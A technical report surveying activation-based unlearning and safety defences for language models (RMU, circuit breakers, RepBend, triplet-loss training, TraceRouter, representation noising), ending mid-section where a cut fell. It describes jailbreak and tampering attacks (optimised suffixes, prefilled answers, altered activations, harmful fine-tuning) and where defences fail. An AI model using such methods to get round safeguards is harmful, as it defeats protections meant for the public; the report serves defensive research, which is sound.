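# Rerouting, Noising and Erasing Harmful Representations in Language Models

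## Background: unlearning by changing activations, and how its aims differ from removing a fact

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses something it learned in training. The field began with privacy, because a company that deletes a person's records at her request still has a model that learned from them. More recently, researchers have tried unlearning on large language models for safety, for instance to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Nobody can list every fact that such help would draw on, so one family of methods trains the model to produce different internal activations for text about the whole subject, rather than targeting single facts.

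Methods that unlearn by changing activations have different aims. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, want the model's internal state to become useless as soon as it starts on a harmful answer, which this report calls rerouting. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, are more concerned with what people do to a model after its release. They push its internal state on harmful text toward random noise, so that further training has less to build on (noising). Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, want the model to respond as if it had never known the concept (erasure). The training procedures look similar, but a model can meet one of these aims and fail to meet another.

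### Activations and the two-part loss

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through a series of layers. At each layer, the model computes one vector of numbers per token. These vectors are called activations, or representations, and those from the last layer determine the probabilities for the next token. A model with 7 billion parameters typically has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each vector. The model computes new activations for every text, while its weights are set during training and then stay the same.

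Ordinary safety training rewards a model for refusing harmful requests. Rosati and colleagues cite ablation and probing studies suggesting that this training suppresses or routes around harmful abilities but leaves them in place. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes related work in which fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) often added only a thin "wrapper" around a capability, and removing the wrapper restored the old behaviour. If that is right, a method that intervenes on the activations rather than the output at least targets the right part of the model, though it may not remove the capability.

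The training needs a forget set, which holds texts the model should process differently, and a retain set, which holds texts it should process as before. The loss, the number that training drives down, has one term that penalises the model for processing the forget set as it used to and another that penalises any change in how it processes the retain set.

The common ancestor of the methods in this family is RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. In the notation of Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, lightly simplified, its loss is

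$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_F}\,\big\lVert h^{(l)}_{\text{new}}(x_F) - c\,u \big\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_R}\,\big\lVert h^{(l)}_{\text{new}}(x_R) - h^{(l)}_{\text{old}}(x_R) \big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $x_F$ is a text from the forget set, $x_R$ is a text from the retain set, and $h^{(l)}$ denotes the activations at a chosen layer $l$. The label "new" marks the model being trained, and "old" marks a frozen copy of the original. The vector $u$ is a random direction, drawn once before training and then held fixed. $c$ sets how far along that direction the activations should go, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain set.

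The target $c\,u$ is the same for every text. If a paragraph on virus assembly and a paragraph on anthrax are both steered to that vector, the layers above cannot distinguish them. Dang and colleagues analyze this formally by assuming that every token of a forget text sits at $c\,u$ plus a small random error. The scores for the next token then no longer depend on the preceding words, but scatter around the scores the upper layers compute from $c\,u$. The model has little confidence in any continuation, and its answers come out wrong or nonsensical. The derivation assumes that the steering has fully succeeded, which is not always true. When the original activations are longer than $c$, the forget term fails to converge, so RMU works less well at middle and late layers. Dang and colleagues' variant, Adaptive RMU, scales $c$ to the length of the activations.

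Li and colleagues compute the loss at one layer and update the weights of only that layer and the two below it. The forget set is a corpus of PubMed papers for biology and a filtered crawl of GitHub for computer security. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They had also assembled retain sets of harmless biology and computing texts, but unrelated material gave better results because training on texts too close to the forget set restored the knowledge being removed. But with Wikitext as the retain set, the model gets no training signal to keep introductory virology, and its scores in virology and computer security dropped sharply along with its scores on hazardous knowledge.

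An early version of the method, called CUT, computed its direction as the difference between the model's activations on "You are a novice at" some hazardous topic and its activations on "You are an expert at" the same topic. It then pushed activations on the forget set in that direction. RMU replaced this direction with a random vector. Gandikota and colleagues' method, ELM (erasure of language memory), again uses the contrast between novice and expert, but applies it to the model's predictions, so the activations change only indirectly.

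Several of these methods use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original weight matrix fixed and adds to it the product of two thin matrices. Training adjusts only the thin matrices. A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns contains about 17 million numbers, while a LoRA addition of rank 16 has about 131,000, less than one percent as many. Zou and colleagues train their circuit breakers this way, and Gandikota and colleagues place LoRA adapters on early layers, where they found that erasure did the least damage to other knowledge. LoRA also reduces the computation needed to retrain a model and undo the unlearning.

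### What WMDP measures

Checking whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge requires a test, but a public test of real weapons knowledge would itself be a hazard. Li and colleagues built WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, to avoid this problem. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions written by academics and technical consultants: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so random guessing scores 25%. The questions cover precursors to the dangerous material, neighbouring topics, or single components of a weapon, where possible components with mainly offensive uses.

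A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that does badly probably lacks the knowledge a weapon-builder would need, while a model that does well may still be unable to combine what it knows. Li and colleagues checked the proxy against 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning. This is some evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for more dangerous ones, but both sets are multiple choice, and a model that fails in that format might still produce the knowledge in another.

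Gandikota and colleagues measured RMU's effect on Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model. Its WMDP score fell from 64.4% to 30.5% in biology and from 44.3% to 27.3% in computer security, while its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, fell from 58.5% to 57.5%. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. This setup has since become standard. For example, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses the WMDP corpora as its forget set and Wikitext as its retain set, and compares its own method with RMU.

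### Two attackers, and what relearning is

An attacker who can only write prompts uses the model through a website or a programming interface. She sees its output, perhaps with token probabilities, and can vary her wording as much as she likes, including by automated search for strings that make the model comply. Li and colleagues have this attacker in mind. In a small experiment, they ran such a search against a 34-billion-parameter model, Yi-34B, using one biology question and one computer-security question. The original model complied in under 50 steps. The version unlearned with CUT still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took over seven hours on a data-centre chip. The gap is large, but two questions are limited evidence.

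Someone who holds the weights can do more. With an open-weight model, which anyone may download, or with stolen weights, an attacker can simply go on training, and the developer has no further say. Rosati and colleagues give this a formal shape. The attacker has a dataset of harmful prompts $X$ with the desired responses $Y$, and looks for parameters

$$\theta[t^*] = \arg\min_{\theta[t]} \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_{\theta[t]}(X), Y\big)$$

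where $M_{\theta[t]}$ is the model after $t$ steps of training and $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary language-modelling loss. The defender picks a measure $g$ of harmfulness and a threshold $\phi$, and the attack succeeds once $g(M_\theta) > \phi$. On this definition a defence need not make the attack impossible. It has to raise the number of steps beyond what the attacker can pay for in time or computing power.

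Without a defence, a model can be made much more harmful with little fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 2 chat model on 1,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs, and its average harmfulness score from a classifier rose from 0.05 to 0.47 in their mildest setting. With 10,000 pairs, it reached 0.74.

A relearning attack is further training of this kind that brings back knowledge or behaviour suppressed in an unlearned model. For knowledge, $g$ could be accuracy on WMDP. Relearning is one form of tampering, which is any change someone makes to a model's weights or activations after release. Some cases fall between the two attackers. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them its weights, and Li and colleagues point out that the provider can run the unlearning after this fine-tuning, just before the model goes into service. Zou and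 colleagues tested attacks that directly change a model's input vectors or activations while it runs but leave its weights alone. They regard these attacks as stand-ins for the worst that an attacker might do.

Li and colleagues state that their work does not address relearning in open models, so if RMU fails under relearning, that does not refute their claims about hosted models. It would bear on their claim that the method removes the knowledge rather than just masking it.

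### The standard for removing a fact

Unlearning for privacy has a clear goal. The unlearned model should be indistinguishable from a model trained from scratch on the same data without the items someone wants forgotten. Dang and colleagues call training from scratch in this way leave-some-out retraining. Repeating it for each request would take far too much compute at the scale of a modern language model, so most unlearning methods try to achieve the same result with less. A stricter, mathematical version of the standard, modeled on differential privacy, bounds how far the unlearned model's distribution may differ from that of the retrained one.

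The best-known test built on this idea is TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 invented 200 authors and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. Since these authors do not exist, a model can only have learned about them from this dataset. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 200 authors, then applies an unlearning method to 2, 10 or 20 of them. For comparison, the experimenter also fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original model on only the remaining authors. This "retain model" is a substitute for retraining from scratch that takes much less compute.

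To compare the two models, Maini and colleagues use what they call the truth ratio. For a question $q$ it is

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a \in A} P(\hat a \mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where $\tilde a$ is a paraphrase of the correct answer, $A$ is a set of wrong answers in the same format, and the exponents correct for length. A model that knows the answer gives a low ratio. A model that has merely learned to say "I don't know" may give a low one too, because the ratio depends on the probabilities and not on what the model chooses to say. The test collects the ratios over the forget set from both models and asks, with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, whether the two distributions differ. A p-value above 0.05 counts as good forgetting, though strictly it only means that this one statistic did not reveal a difference.

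The test can distinguish a model trained on the authors from one that was not. For Llama-2-7B and 20 authors, the p-value was about $2 \times 10^{-19}$. None of the four simple methods that Maini and colleagues tried did well. With 2 authors to forget, none reached a p-value of 0.05. With more authors, some runs scored high on forgetting, but the models were no longer usable and often wrote gibberish about everything. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for unlearning in language models.

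### Why the standard fits a hazardous field poorly

The retraining standard requires a complete list of the data to be forgotten. In TOFU, the forget set is complete by construction. Nobody has such a list for bioweapons knowledge, because the relevant sentences are scattered through trillions of tokens of web text, many of them in documents about something else. Nobody can therefore train the reference model needed to check the result of unlearning. Li and colleagues' forget corpus is a sample meant to represent the whole field. They do not let the method train on the WMDP questions, because they want it to generalise from the sample to knowledge that the sample leaves out.

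Even if somebody could list all the papers to remove, it is not obvious that an unlearned model should match one trained without them. A model that had read every biology textbook but none of the listed papers might still work out much of what they contain, and an unlearned model that matched it perfectly would still be hazardous. Lengthening the list enough to prevent this would also remove much of ordinary biology. Maini and colleagues see a similar difficulty with very famous people. They ask what it would mean to forget a former president, and they expect deletion requests to concern people who appear in only a few documents.

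The idea of removing particular training documents fits behaviour even less well. A model that will write a threatening letter puts it together from ordinary English, so there is no particular document one could remove to prevent it. Partly for this reason, Maini and colleagues leave "behavior level" unlearning out of their benchmark and treat it as part of the separate field of alignment.

The standard of matching a model that never saw a text also offers no protection against retraining, because such a model can still learn the text. Rosati and colleagues tested an extreme case, a network with random weights and therefore no prior knowledge. After training on 10,000 harmful examples, it scored 0.86 for harmfulness, more than the ordinary model under the same attack. They caution that it was probably just mimicking text from the dataset, but its lack of prior knowledge still didn't keep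 the score low. Resisting an attacker who has the weights and a good dataset therefore requires more than matching a model that never learned the material.

### Four aims, and one novel

The table compares the four aims, and RMU fits partly under two of them. Li and colleagues describe its purpose as removing knowledge, which is close to erasure, but its effect on activations is closer to rerouting. Zou and colleagues present their own method as an extension of RMU.

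| Aim | What is targeted | What the model should do afterwards | Attacker assumed | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact removal, as in Maini and colleagues | Listed items in the training data | Behave like a model that trained without them | None in particular; an auditor compares two models | A statistical test cannot tell the unlearned model from the retain model, and other abilities survive |
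| Rerouting, as in Zou and colleagues | Internal states that lead to harmful output | Break off, refuse or turn incoherent once a harmful answer starts | Someone who writes prompts, up to one who alters activations while the model runs | Few harmful answers, even under attacks that played no part in training |
| Noising, as in Rosati and colleagues | Information in the activations that harmful fine-tuning could use | Stay harmless under harmful fine-tuning, and still learn harmless tasks | Someone who holds the weights and retrains them | The attack costs more training than the attacker can afford |
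| Erasure, as in Gandikota and colleagues | A whole concept | Write fluently, as someone ignorant of the concept would | Someone who writes prompts, including optimised ones | Near-random scores on the concept, fluent text, and other abilities intact |

A harmless example makes the differences easier to see. A model knows the plot of a detective novel in which the gardener stole the necklace, and the publisher wants the model to stop giving the ending away.

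Under fact removal, she would hand over the novel and whatever reviews and plot summaries she can find. Afterwards, the model should rate "the gardener" exactly as likely as a model retrained without those documents would. If she missed a review that names the thief, the model may still name him and meet this standard, because the retrained model would have been trained on that review too.

Rerouting aims to stop the model from retelling the plot. When a reader asks who took the necklace, the model begins to answer, but its activations move away from the ones that used to lead to the gardener's name. The model may then refuse or produce nonsense, and either result is acceptable. For this aim, it doesn't matter whether the plot is still in the weights, as long as no prompt can extract it.

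Noising is meant to defend against someone like a fan who has downloaded the model and plans to train it on plot summaries until it talks about the book again. The defender tries to make the activations on passages about the plot carry as little information as possible about those passages, so that the fan's training has to start from nearly nothing. The defence succeeds if the fan runs out of money before the model relearns the plot. The model should still be able to learn the plot of another novel at the usual speed. This is a strange goal, because even a model that had never seen the book would learn its plot quite easily from the same summaries.

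Erasure aims for a model that responds like a person who never read the book. Asked about the necklace, it should reply in good English, perhaps with a wrong guess, and it should score about 25% on four-option questions about the plot. Nonsense was acceptable under rerouting but counts as a failure here, partly because it reveals that someone has tampered with the subject. The goal is close to that of fact removal, but the standard of comparison is different. There is no retrained model to compare against, so Gandikota and colleagues take their target from the original model's predictions of how a novice, rather than an expert, would write.

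They tried this on fiction, using 3,000 passages from the Harry Potter books and a Llama 2 chat model. Harry Potter had been a test case since 2023, when Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich trained a model to forget the series. Maini and colleagues report that other researchers soon showed the model had retained some knowledge of it.

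## Rerouting: making harmful internal states unusable

People get around a chat model's refusal training by searching for prompts that it does not cover. A developer can add those prompts to the training data, which is called adversarial training. Zou and colleagues argue that this generalises poorly. A model trained against one kind of attack is often still vulnerable to another, and it usually loses some general ability. Filters on the model's input and output are cumbersome to run, and skilled attackers get past them too.

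Zou and colleagues' method starts from the harmful answer instead of the prompt. Someone who wants a threatening letter can ask for it directly, in Zulu, as part of a play, or with a string of machine-optimised characters at the end. In each case, a model that complies has to write a threatening letter, and the researchers assume that the internal states it passes through while writing do not depend on the attack. If training makes those states useless for writing the letter, developers only have to collect a good range of harmful outputs and don't need to anticipate the prompts.

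They add that a language model writes one token at a time, so an attacker has to keep it complying through the whole answer, while a defence inside the model can interrupt at any token. Refusal training mostly can't interrupt an answer partway through, because a model that has written the first words of a harmful answer tends to continue.

Most of this argument depends on the assumption about shared internal states, which is an empirical claim. An attack that produced the same letter through unfamiliar states would get around the defence. Attacks that directly alter the model's input vectors or activations are therefore a better test than another clever prompt.

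### The loss, step by step

The method is called representation rerouting (RR). It compares a frozen copy of the original model with a copy that has trainable LoRA additions. At each training step $t$ out of $T$, the algorithm draws a batch of harmful texts $x_F$ and a batch of harmless texts $x_R$, runs both models on them, and computes

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Big(1-\frac{t}{2T}\Big)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_{\text{old}}(x_F),\,h_{\text{new}}(x_F))\big) \;+\; \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\big\lVert h_{\text{old}}(x_R)-h_{\text{new}}(x_R)\big\rVert_2$$

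The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero.

Suppose each activation vector had only two numbers and the original model computed (3, 4) for some harmful token. If the edited model computes (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and both vectors have length 5, so the loss is 24/25 = 0.96 and training pushes the new vector further away from (3, 4). If it computes (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the loss is 0. The loss is also 0 for (−3, −4), because the cosine is −1 and ReLU turns negative values into 0.

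Training stops pushing the new activations away from the old ones once the two are at right angles. Going further would help an observer recover the original direction, because a cosine of −1 determines it as well as a cosine of 1 does, while a right angle in a space of 4,096 dimensions leaves 4,095 dimensions in which it could lie. The loss also doesn't limit the length of the new activations. If the original activation is (3, 4), both (4, −3) and (40, −30) give a loss of 0. Zou and colleagues observed that the activations often became much longer once the circuit breaker had triggered, although no term in the loss rewards this.

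The two coefficients change during training. For Llama-3-8B, a chat model from Meta, $\alpha$ is 10 and training takes 150 steps. The weight on rerouting starts at about 10 and the weight on the retain term at almost 0. Halfway through they are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. Early training therefore focuses on disrupting the harmful states, and later training gives more weight to keeping the harmless ones unchanged. For Mistral-7B, the other main test model, $\alpha$ is 5. For both models, the loss uses the activations at layers 10 and 20, and the LoRA additions are in every linear layer up to layer 20. A run takes 20 minutes on one data-centre chip.

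### Choosing the harmful text

An uncensored language model wrote the harmful training examples, each a short request with an answer. Zou and colleagues removed any example that closely resembled a request in HarmBench, the standard collection of harmful requests they later used for testing. Their retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

Llama-3 posed a problem that Mistral did not, because it already refuses many harmful requests. When it reads such a request, its activations may reflect the coming refusal more than the harmful answer. Rerouting those activations would damage the refusal and might miss the ones that produce the harmful answer. The fix was to add training text with the requests deleted and only the harmful answers kept, so that the model processes answers it would not normally begin. Adding this text lowered average attack success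 on Llama-3 from 5.8% to 2.5%.

Llama-3's retain set also included examples of refusals. Without them, attack success fell further, to 0.6%, but the model lost more of its general ability.

### Why a right angle and not a random target

RMU, the obvious starting point, steers every harmful text to one fixed random vector. Zou and colleagues object that the vector's length needs a lot of tuning and that the problem gives no reason to use a random vector. They want a state that is as unhelpful as possible for the original harmful process, and requiring the new state to be at a right angle to the original expresses this directly.

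In their ablation on Llama-3, the RMU loss failed to converge. This may be the problem that Dang and colleagues analysed, where the original activations are longer than the target. A variant that drew a new random vector with positive entries at each step converged, but attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for RR. On Mistral, the RMU loss trained without trouble, and attacks succeeded less often than with RR (2.8% compared with 7.0%). However, the model scored 7.1 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 7.5 for RR. RR's cosine loss therefore trains more reliably and preserves more of the model's ability, but it does not always give the stronger defence.

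### What the 2024 tests found

Zou and colleagues tested each model on harmful requests from HarmBench, both without an attack and under nine attacks that were not used to train the rerouted models. The table gives the percentage of requests each model complied with, as judged by the benchmark's own classifier and checked by hand. The adversarially trained model is R2D2, a version of Mistral trained against one of these attacks, the optimised string.

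| Attack | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, adversarially trained | Mistral-7B with RR | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B with RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| Second language model refines the prompt | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Optimised string of tokens | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
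| Optimised input vectors | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Altered activations | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

The row for answers that the attacker has begun fits the argument best. Llama-3 continued the harmful answer 85% of the time, which suggests that its refusals depended heavily on the first few words. RR reduced the rate to 3%. Adversarial training did slightly better than RR against the attack used in training and much worse against most of the others. RR's weakest result was on Mistral, where prompts refined by a second language model still succeeded 23% of the time.

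Circuit breakers reduced the models' abilities only slightly. MT-Bench scores fell from 7.60 to 7.53 on Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 on Llama-3, while adversarial training lowered Mistral's score to 6.00. Models with circuit breakers also refused harmless requests more often. On 500 real, non-toxic user requests, Llama-3's refusal rate nearly tripled, from 2.2% to 6.2%, though Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6% of the same requests.

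A model under attack often begins the harmful answer, then switches to meaningless text before it writes anything useful. In other cases, the activations change before the model writes its first word.

#### Transfer across kinds of harm

If the training data only has to cover harmful outputs, developers need to know how well protection against some outputs extends to others. Zou and colleagues divided their training data into six categories of harm, trained a separate Llama-3 on each, and tested every model on every category. Each model did well on its own category. Its robustness on the others depended on how similar they were to its training data, and training on broad categories such as illegal activities transferred better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime. Mistral was less sensitive to the choice of training category. At least on Llama-3, rerouting may therefore give little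 protection against harms unlike those in the training set, so developers still have to list the harms they want to cover, though not the prompts that could elicit them.

#### Reading harmful states instead of changing them

If a harmful answer has a recognisable internal state, one could leave the model unchanged and watch for that state. To test this, Zou and colleagues trained probes (small classifiers) on activations from the same harmful and harmless texts. As soon as a probe flagged a token, the system stopped the answer and substituted a refusal. They set the threshold so that the probes interrupted harmless conversations about as often as RR did.

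Averaged over five conditions, a probe with two hidden layers reduced attack success on Mistral from 80.6% to 14.3%, while RR reduced it to 11.2%. On Llama-3, the probe reduced attack success from 32.6% to 6.8%, and RR reduced it to 3.1%. The probe did better than RR on Mistral under optimised input vectors, where attack success was 13.0% with the probe and 15.7% with RR. The attackers did not know about the probe or try to fool it, so these results probably overstate its effectiveness. Even so, monitoring the states alone achieved most of RR's reduction in attack success, and a developer could use both methods.

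#### Images and agents

Attackers can make a model that takes images comply with harmful requests by slightly changing an image's pixels. Zou and colleagues applied RR to the language part of such a model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B, and did not change its image encoder. On 133 harmful pairs of image and text, with the images optimised for this attack, the original model complied 91.0% of the time and the model with RR 14.3%. A written instruction to avoid harmful answers did not help, as the model still complied 96.2% of the time. Image classifiers have never withstood this sort of attack without a steep loss of accuracy. The task here is easier in one respect, because the model only has to avoid harmful text and doesn't have to describe the altered image correctly.

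They also built a test for agents, which are models that act by calling functions, such as one that sends an email. The test has 100 harmful requests with matching functions. Llama-3 made the harmful call in 58% of cases, and in 82% when the tester forced its reply to begin with the function's name. With RR, these figures fell to 8% and 14%, and the model's score on an ordinary test of function calling rose from 74.8 to 76.0.

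Zou and colleagues limit their claims to single-turn conversations, in which the attacker sends one message and gets one answer. Their tests don't show how well RR resists an attacker who works toward a harmful answer over many turns. Researchers who later re-tested the released models, including Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, found that attacks succeeded more often than reported in 2024.

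### Giving the harmful states somewhere to go

The RR loss pushes harmful activations away from their old direction, but it does not specify a destination. Several later methods add one.

Representation bending, or RepBend, comes from Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*. Its loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert v_s\rVert_2 \;-\; \alpha\lVert v_u\rVert_2 \;-\; \beta\,\overline{\cos}(A_u) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}$$

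The vector $v_s$ is the change in activations on safe text, which training keeps small, and $v_u$ is the change on unsafe text, which training makes large. The set $A_u$ contains new activations on harmful requests, and $\overline{\cos}$ is the average cosine between all pairs in it. The third term therefore makes these activations point in more similar directions. The last term keeps the model's next-token probabilities on safe text close to the original ones.

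The set $A_u$ includes harmful requests followed by refusals and harmful requests followed by harmful answers. Since the first term also treats refusals as safe text and preserves their representations, the harmful states should move toward refusal. In one example, the model refused a harmful request with high confidence, but when the experimenters forced it to begin complying, it switched to random tokens, much as a model with RR does.

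The second term has no lower bound. In the two-number example, moving (3, 4) to (4, −3) is a change of about 7.1, moving it to (−3, −4) is a change of 10, and moving it to (−30, −40) is a change of 55. The loss keeps falling as the change grows. Simko and colleagues point out that training can drive the loss toward negative infinity and needs careful stopping rules. Yousefpour and colleagues report that their results are sometimes sensitive to the weights on the loss terms.

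Yousefpour and colleagues tested RepBend and RR on eight sets of attacks. On Llama-3, the attacks succeeded an average of 3.1% of the time with RepBend, compared with 8.0% for the released RR model and 8.6% for one they trained with RR themselves. On Mistral, the averages were 3.25% with RepBend, 11.7% for the released RR model and 19.2% for the one they trained. They also found that fine-tuning on unsafe data brought the harmful content back.

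Two studies disagree about how much RepBend harms general ability. Yousefpour and colleagues found that Llama-3's average over eight tests of ability fell only from 67.1 to 65.9. Simko and colleagues tested the released model and saw its accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fall from 75% to 49%. That mathematics test is one of the eight, and a 26-point drop on it would alone lower the average by more than three points. Different test settings could explain the discrepancy, but the claim that RepBend does little harm to general ability is less secure than the first results suggest.

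#### Contrastive representation learning

Simko and colleagues treat the problem as contrastive learning, which trains a model to place similar inputs close together in its activations and dissimilar ones far apart. They show that RR is already a contrastive method. An early contrastive loss penalises a pair of vectors by $\max(0, m-d)$, where $d$ is the distance between them and $m$ is a margin. With $d = 1-\cos$ and $m = 1$, the penalty becomes $\max(0, \cos)$, which is the rerouting term.

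They then replace it with a triplet loss, which compares two distances instead of looking at one. Let $\bar h$ be the average of the new activations over the harmful texts in a batch. The terms for harmful and harmless text are

$$\mathcal{L}_F = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(d(h_{\text{new}}(x_F),\bar h) - d(h_{\text{new}}(x_F),h_{\text{old}}(x_F)) + m_F\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_R = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(d(h_{\text{new}}(x_R),h_{\text{old}}(x_R)) - d(h_{\text{new}}(x_R),\bar h) + m_R\big)$$

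The harmful term reaches zero only when the new activation is closer to the other harmful activations than to its old value by at least the margin. In the two-number example, take the edited vector (4, −3), which RR would not change further, and suppose the harmful average is (4, 0). The vector is 3 away from the average and about 7.1 away from its original value. With a margin of 5, the loss is 3 − 7.1 + 5 = 0.9, so training would still change the vector.

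The harmless term keeps activations on harmless text near their original values and, unlike RR and RepBend, explicitly keeps them away from the harmful cluster. As in RepBend, another term keeps the next-token probabilities on harmless text close to the original ones. When Simko and colleagues removed the cluster from both the harmful and harmless terms, the model performed about as well as one trained with RR, as expected from their derivation.

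Their second change is to the data. A model that refuses a plain harmful request does not produce the activations that lead to a harmful answer, which is also why the harmful requests were deleted from RR's training text. Simko and colleagues therefore insert a small attack module at a random layer and train it to make the model comply. They collect harmful activations with the module switched on and retrain it from time to time as the defence improves. This slows training to as much as 12 hours on a single chip for Llama-3-8B, compared with 20 minutes for RR.

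They tested the defences on Llama-3 by attacking it with optimised input vectors. They tried six configurations of the attack on each of 41 harmful requests and kept the most harmful response to each request. They measured success with StrongREJECT, a classifier that grades how harmful a whole response is. The attack succeeded on 90% of requests with the original model, 29% with RR, 39% with RepBend, 12% with the triplet loss alone and 5% with the triplet loss plus the attack module.

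HarmBench's classifier gave very different figures, 90% for RR and 76% for the triplet loss with the attack module. According to Simko and colleagues, this classifier tends to score a response on its opening words, even when the rest is nonsense. Since a model with RR often starts a harmful answer and then becomes incoherent, the StrongREJECT figure is probably fairer. It is still about three times the 9.6% that Zou and colleagues reported for this kind of attack, although keeping the worst of six attempts accounts for some of the difference.

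The choice of attack configuration can change which defense looks better. Under one of the six configurations, attacks succeeded 20% of the time against RepBend and 2% against RR, as measured by StrongREJECT. Under another, the rates were 2% and 12%. The rate against the triplet loss with the attack module never exceeded 2.4%. Attacks succeeded more often on Mistral than on Llama-3, though the triplet loss still did better than RR.

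A related method, *SafeInt* (2025), uses a classifier and a contrastive loss to move the activations of disguised requests toward those of plainly unsafe ones. The activations of plainly unsafe requests already form a harmful cluster in the model, so the model should refuse a disguised request as it would the plain version.

#### Following the harmful state through the layers

RR, RepBend and the triplet loss all act on whole activation vectors at chosen layers. *TraceRouter* (2026) instead tries to find the route by which harmful content travels from layer to layer, and suppresses only that route. In *TraceRouter++*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the search but replace the suppression with a gentler intervention. It adjusts selected numbers in the activations as the model runs, without training the model on a new loss.

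Shi and colleagues begin the search at the first layer where attention on harmful prompts clearly differs from attention on matched harmless ones. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses activations as many features with only a few active at a time, to find the features that respond most to harmful prompts. They then set the corresponding numbers in the activations to zero and record which numbers in later layers change the most, and these make up the route.

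For each number $k$ on the route, they collect its values on unsafe inputs, with cumulative distribution $F_{X_k}$, and on safe ones, with cumulative distribution $F_{Y_k}$. A new value $v$ then becomes

$$T_k(v) = F_{Y_k}^{-1}\big(F_{X_k}(v)\big)$$

A value at the 90th percentile among unsafe inputs becomes the value at the 90th percentile among safe ones. Numbers off the route keep their values at that point, although later layers may mix them with the altered ones. This is a one-dimensional version of optimal transport, the theory of turning one distribution into another with the least total change, and it treats each number separately. After the mapping, the individual distributions matched almost perfectly, with a residual of 0.1%, but the joint distribution was still off by 33%, so the adjusted numbers still occur in unusual combinations.

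Shi and colleagues report that, with their method, Llama-3 withstood an average of 99.5% of attempts across five kinds of attack, compared with 97.4% with circuit breakers. Mistral withstood 98.8%, compared with 90.6%. Llama-3 also refused slightly fewer harmless requests with their method, 3.5% against 4.4%. All five attacks use text, either in the prompt or as the start of the answer. The comparison therefore omits optimised input vectors, the attack that had worked best against circuit breakers on Llama-3. Circuit breakers already withstood nearly all the text attacks on that model, which left little room for improvement.

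In one check, Shi and colleagues found that strengthening the traced route in Llama-3 raised the share of attacks the model withstood from 63.2% to 75.8%, while weakening the route lowered the share to 61.4%. They attribute the gain to stronger refusals. If they are right, the route that responds to harmful prompts in a chat model also carries the model's refusal, and shutting it off entirely could make the model less safe.

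## Noising: removing what harmful fine-tuning builds on

Someone who has downloaded a model can leave out the adjustments that Shi and colleagues make while it runs, and can retrain weights that contain circuit breakers. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out that the defender acts once, before release, while the attacker decides how long to train. Rosati and colleagues conclude that a defence has to change the starting point for retraining.

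More refusal training doesn't remove what harmful fine-tuning builds on. When Rosati and colleagues gave a Llama 2 chat model 10,000 additional examples of refusals and then attacked it, it became more harmful than the ordinary model in every setting they tried. Under the mildest attack, its harmfulness score was 0.75, versus 0.47 for the ordinary model. Their method, representation noising (RepNoise), changes the model's activations on harmful text instead.

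### Four conditions for a successful defence

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an earlier paper by Rosati and several of the same co-authors, calls a model "immunized" if it meets four conditions.

The first is resistance, which can be strong or weak. Under strong resistance, the model's harmfulness never exceeds the defender's threshold $\phi$, however long the attacker trains. The paper suggests that this might take cryptography, so that nobody could modify the weights without authorisation. Weak resistance only requires that the attack cost more than the attacker can pay, and this is the version RepNoise pursues. With $g$ again the measure of harmfulness and $M^*_{\theta[t]}$ the defended model after $t$ steps of the attack, the defender wants

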